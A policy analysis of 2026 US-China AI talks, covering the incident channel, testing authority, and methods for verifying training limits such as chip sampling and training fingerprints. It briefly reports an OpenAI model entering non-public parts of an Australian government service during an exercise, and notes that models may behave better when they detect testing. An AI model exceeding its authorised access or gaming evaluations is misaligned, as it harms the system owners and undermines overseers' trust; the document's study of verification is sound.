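Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The terms appear instead in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and in a White House fact sheet, which Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes:

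| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration treats the two terms as synonyms, so the difference probably has little effect on the scope of the talks. One side could still argue later that a fault in an ordinary chatbot was not a "super intelligence" incident.

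The governments disagree more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the visit, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

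On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Hours later, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026), but his ministry's list includes only the exchange of views and the incident channel.

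### What the incident channel leaves open

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. Neither the exchange nor any results from it have been confirmed.

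EconoTimes found that the public statements left open which incidents either side should report, who would staff the channel, and what each government should do after an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what a notification would contain.

A recent accident shows why the threshold matters. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached patient records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American cyberattack. But it is not publicly known whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing, since the model apparently did little damage. A workable rule could require an alert whenever one country's AI system enters a computer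 network in the other without permission, regardless of the harm done.

A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn others. California usually gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and they report to the state, not to the Treasury in Washington. An alert two weeks late would do little to prevent a misunderstanding. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the plan.

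Even a fast channel fails if nobody answers. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help. He thinks the two sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities to set up these measures.

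This channel may not cover military incidents. Under a separate item in China's list, the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If a software fault sent an autonomous drone across a border, officials on both sides would first have to work out which channel to use.

### Who can decide and who can test

An agreement on testing would need people who can run the tests and people who can make companies take them. Asia Society found that in both countries these are mostly different people, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap":

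| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Control releases | No general authority; Commerce has used export controls | Cyberspace Administration, for generative AI services |
| Assess security threats | National Security Agency and other agencies | State and public security ministries; the army |
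| Set industrial policy | Commerce Department | Planning commission and industry ministry |
| Negotiate | Treasury, with a possible role for the State Department | He Lifeng; foreign and commerce ministries |

If the two governments agreed that developers must test every frontier model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, CAISI could design the test but could not make xAI take it. In China, the Shanghai laboratory could run the test but could not order Moonshot to wait for the result. The Cyberspace Administration could hold back a chatbot, but its assessments have concentrated on content. The diplomats who signed the agreement would have no power over these bodies, so each government would first have to give one of them new authority.

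The American testers' position is insecure. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days in the job because of the head's earlier work for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations, although its joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3 appeared the next month. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does not test models itself. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

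Asia Society expects progress to take at least one to two years and suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start. Neither government wants terrorists to gain such weapons. Since 2024, the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting, so some of the skill needed for such assessments exists. Cyberattacks are a more urgent danger but harder to discuss, because each government may use its own cyber abilities against the other.

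### Five ways to check an agreement

At the UN Security Council in September, Dario Amodei proposed that governments begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have begun with the alerts, which are easier because neither side has to let the other look inside its laboratories. A limit on training or deployment would need some combination of these methods:

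| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions with other evidence | Size, place and timing of large projects | Could start soon |
| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips or work at a known site | Equipment, customers and possibly research | Needs an agreement and trained inspectors |
| Chip-based measures | Where chips are; perhaps what they train | Chip locations and records of use | Location checks are feasible; training checks are experimental |
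| Outside model evaluations | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | The model's flaws, and its weights if testers receive them | In use, mostly within one country or on open models |
| Protected reporting | Hidden projects and falsified tests | Trade secrets and the person reporting | Some national laws; nothing between rivals |

Each country would declare its large data centres and its training runs above an agreed size, and the other methods would be used to check those declarations. Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU requires notification at 10²⁵ operations.

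Runs of this size are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A developer would need about 32,000 of these chips to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Including cooling, the chips would use roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. If a government left such a site off its list, satellite images, electricity records and chip sales could all reveal it.

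Inspectors at a declared site could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of the chips were secretly training a banned model, inspectors who checked the work of 60 random chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips. If the share were 1%, the chance would fall to 45%, and inspectors would have to check about 300 chips to reach 95%. Sampling cannot find a data centre that nobody has declared. A company would also worry that inspectors might learn its methods or see its customers' data.

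Some compliance checks could use the chips themselves. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded request and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. This can expose smuggling but doesn't show what the chip is being used for.

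In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a model was trained. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model during training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether the result matched the fingerprint. The method needs suitable chips and a secure place to repeat the training, since the record contains the developer's training data.

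Distrust of the chips is another obstacle. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. China is unlikely to accept monitoring that only an American company can inspect, and American measures would not cover Chinese-made chips. Engineers from both countries would have to examine the design.

Outside evaluations are closer to current practice, but access is uneven. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, while Chinese testers cannot download Claude or GPT at all. Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, and Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily take this argument as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

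Each country could instead run a jointly written test on its own models in front of observers from the other, who would see the scores but not the weights. The observers would also need proof that the tested model was the one on sale, such as matching fingerprints of the two sets of weights. Even then, a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use.

Employees can reveal what the other methods miss, such as a false declaration or a test that a manager had rewritten. California protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but an engineer who reported the same risks to a rival government could face prosecution for espionage. A workable international system would therefore need a neutral body that both governments authorise to receive reports, and some guarantee that neither government would punish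 people for using it.

### Why software and weapons are harder to check

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI to verify because they need so much equipment. Finished models are harder to track. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. It can run on one or two servers, which an inspector may never find even if they know the location of every large data centre. Developers can also improve a finished model with far less computing power than they used to train it, or train a smaller model on its answers. A limit based only on the size of training runs would miss some of this work.

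Compliance is even harder to check in military use. A government may let foreigners into a commercial data centre, but it has good reason to keep them out of a command post, where they could learn its war plans. Even as the supplier, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so a Chinese inspector would have little chance of finding out. Inspecting weapons may not help, because an update can change how a drone chooses its targets after the inspectors have left.

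Governments could still make limited checks, such as exchanging summaries of their weapons tests, inviting observers to demonstrations or preserving a weapon's records for an investigation after an accident. These measures could build some confidence, but they would not prove that an army used the same settings in battle as in the tests or demonstrations.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States shared a safety method with a rival at the height of the Cold War. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The United States stood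 to benefit if the Soviet Union used similar locks, because a Soviet officer who launched a weapon without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted.

The Soviet Union later developed locks of its own, though it is unclear how much the American example contributed. Competition continued, and the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

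The Americans could safely share the idea because it helped the Soviet Union control its weapons without making them more powerful, and because the Americans kept the codes and detailed designs secret. Some AI safety methods have the same property. For example, advice on preventing a test model from reaching the internet would help a Chinese laboratory contain an accident without teaching it to train a stronger model. A detailed test for hacking ability is less suitable for sharing, since a developer could also train its model to pass it.

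From the mid-1990s, American and Chinese laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and they demonstrated some of these methods in Beijing in 1998. The programme stopped after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Accusations of distillation could end AI exchanges in the same way, even if the exchanges had leaked nothing.

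### What a careless rival could gain

Opponents of talks reasonably worry that an incident report can reveal what a new model can do, and that a list of failed safeguards can help an attacker. But the governments can choose what to exchange. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that omits sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. Refusing to discuss safety also does little to stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, because they can already collect the models' answers.

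A rival may also use talks to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* interpreted Xi's approach to the May summit as an attempt to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. That interpretation concerns the whole US-China relationship, but AI talks could serve the same purpose if Washington delayed restrictions to protect the talks. The September agreement does not require such a delay, and neither side has to slow its research during the talks.

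The danger would be greater if the two countries agreed to a pause. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries promise to stop training larger models for six months. If Chinese developers secretly continued at their usual pace, the American lead would fall to two months. If inspectors caught them after one month and American developers resumed at once, the lead would be seven months. How quickly cheating can be detected therefore limits how long a pause either side can safely accept. China has at least as much reason to insist on quick detection, because if American developers secretly continued instead, their lead would grow from eight months to fourteen.
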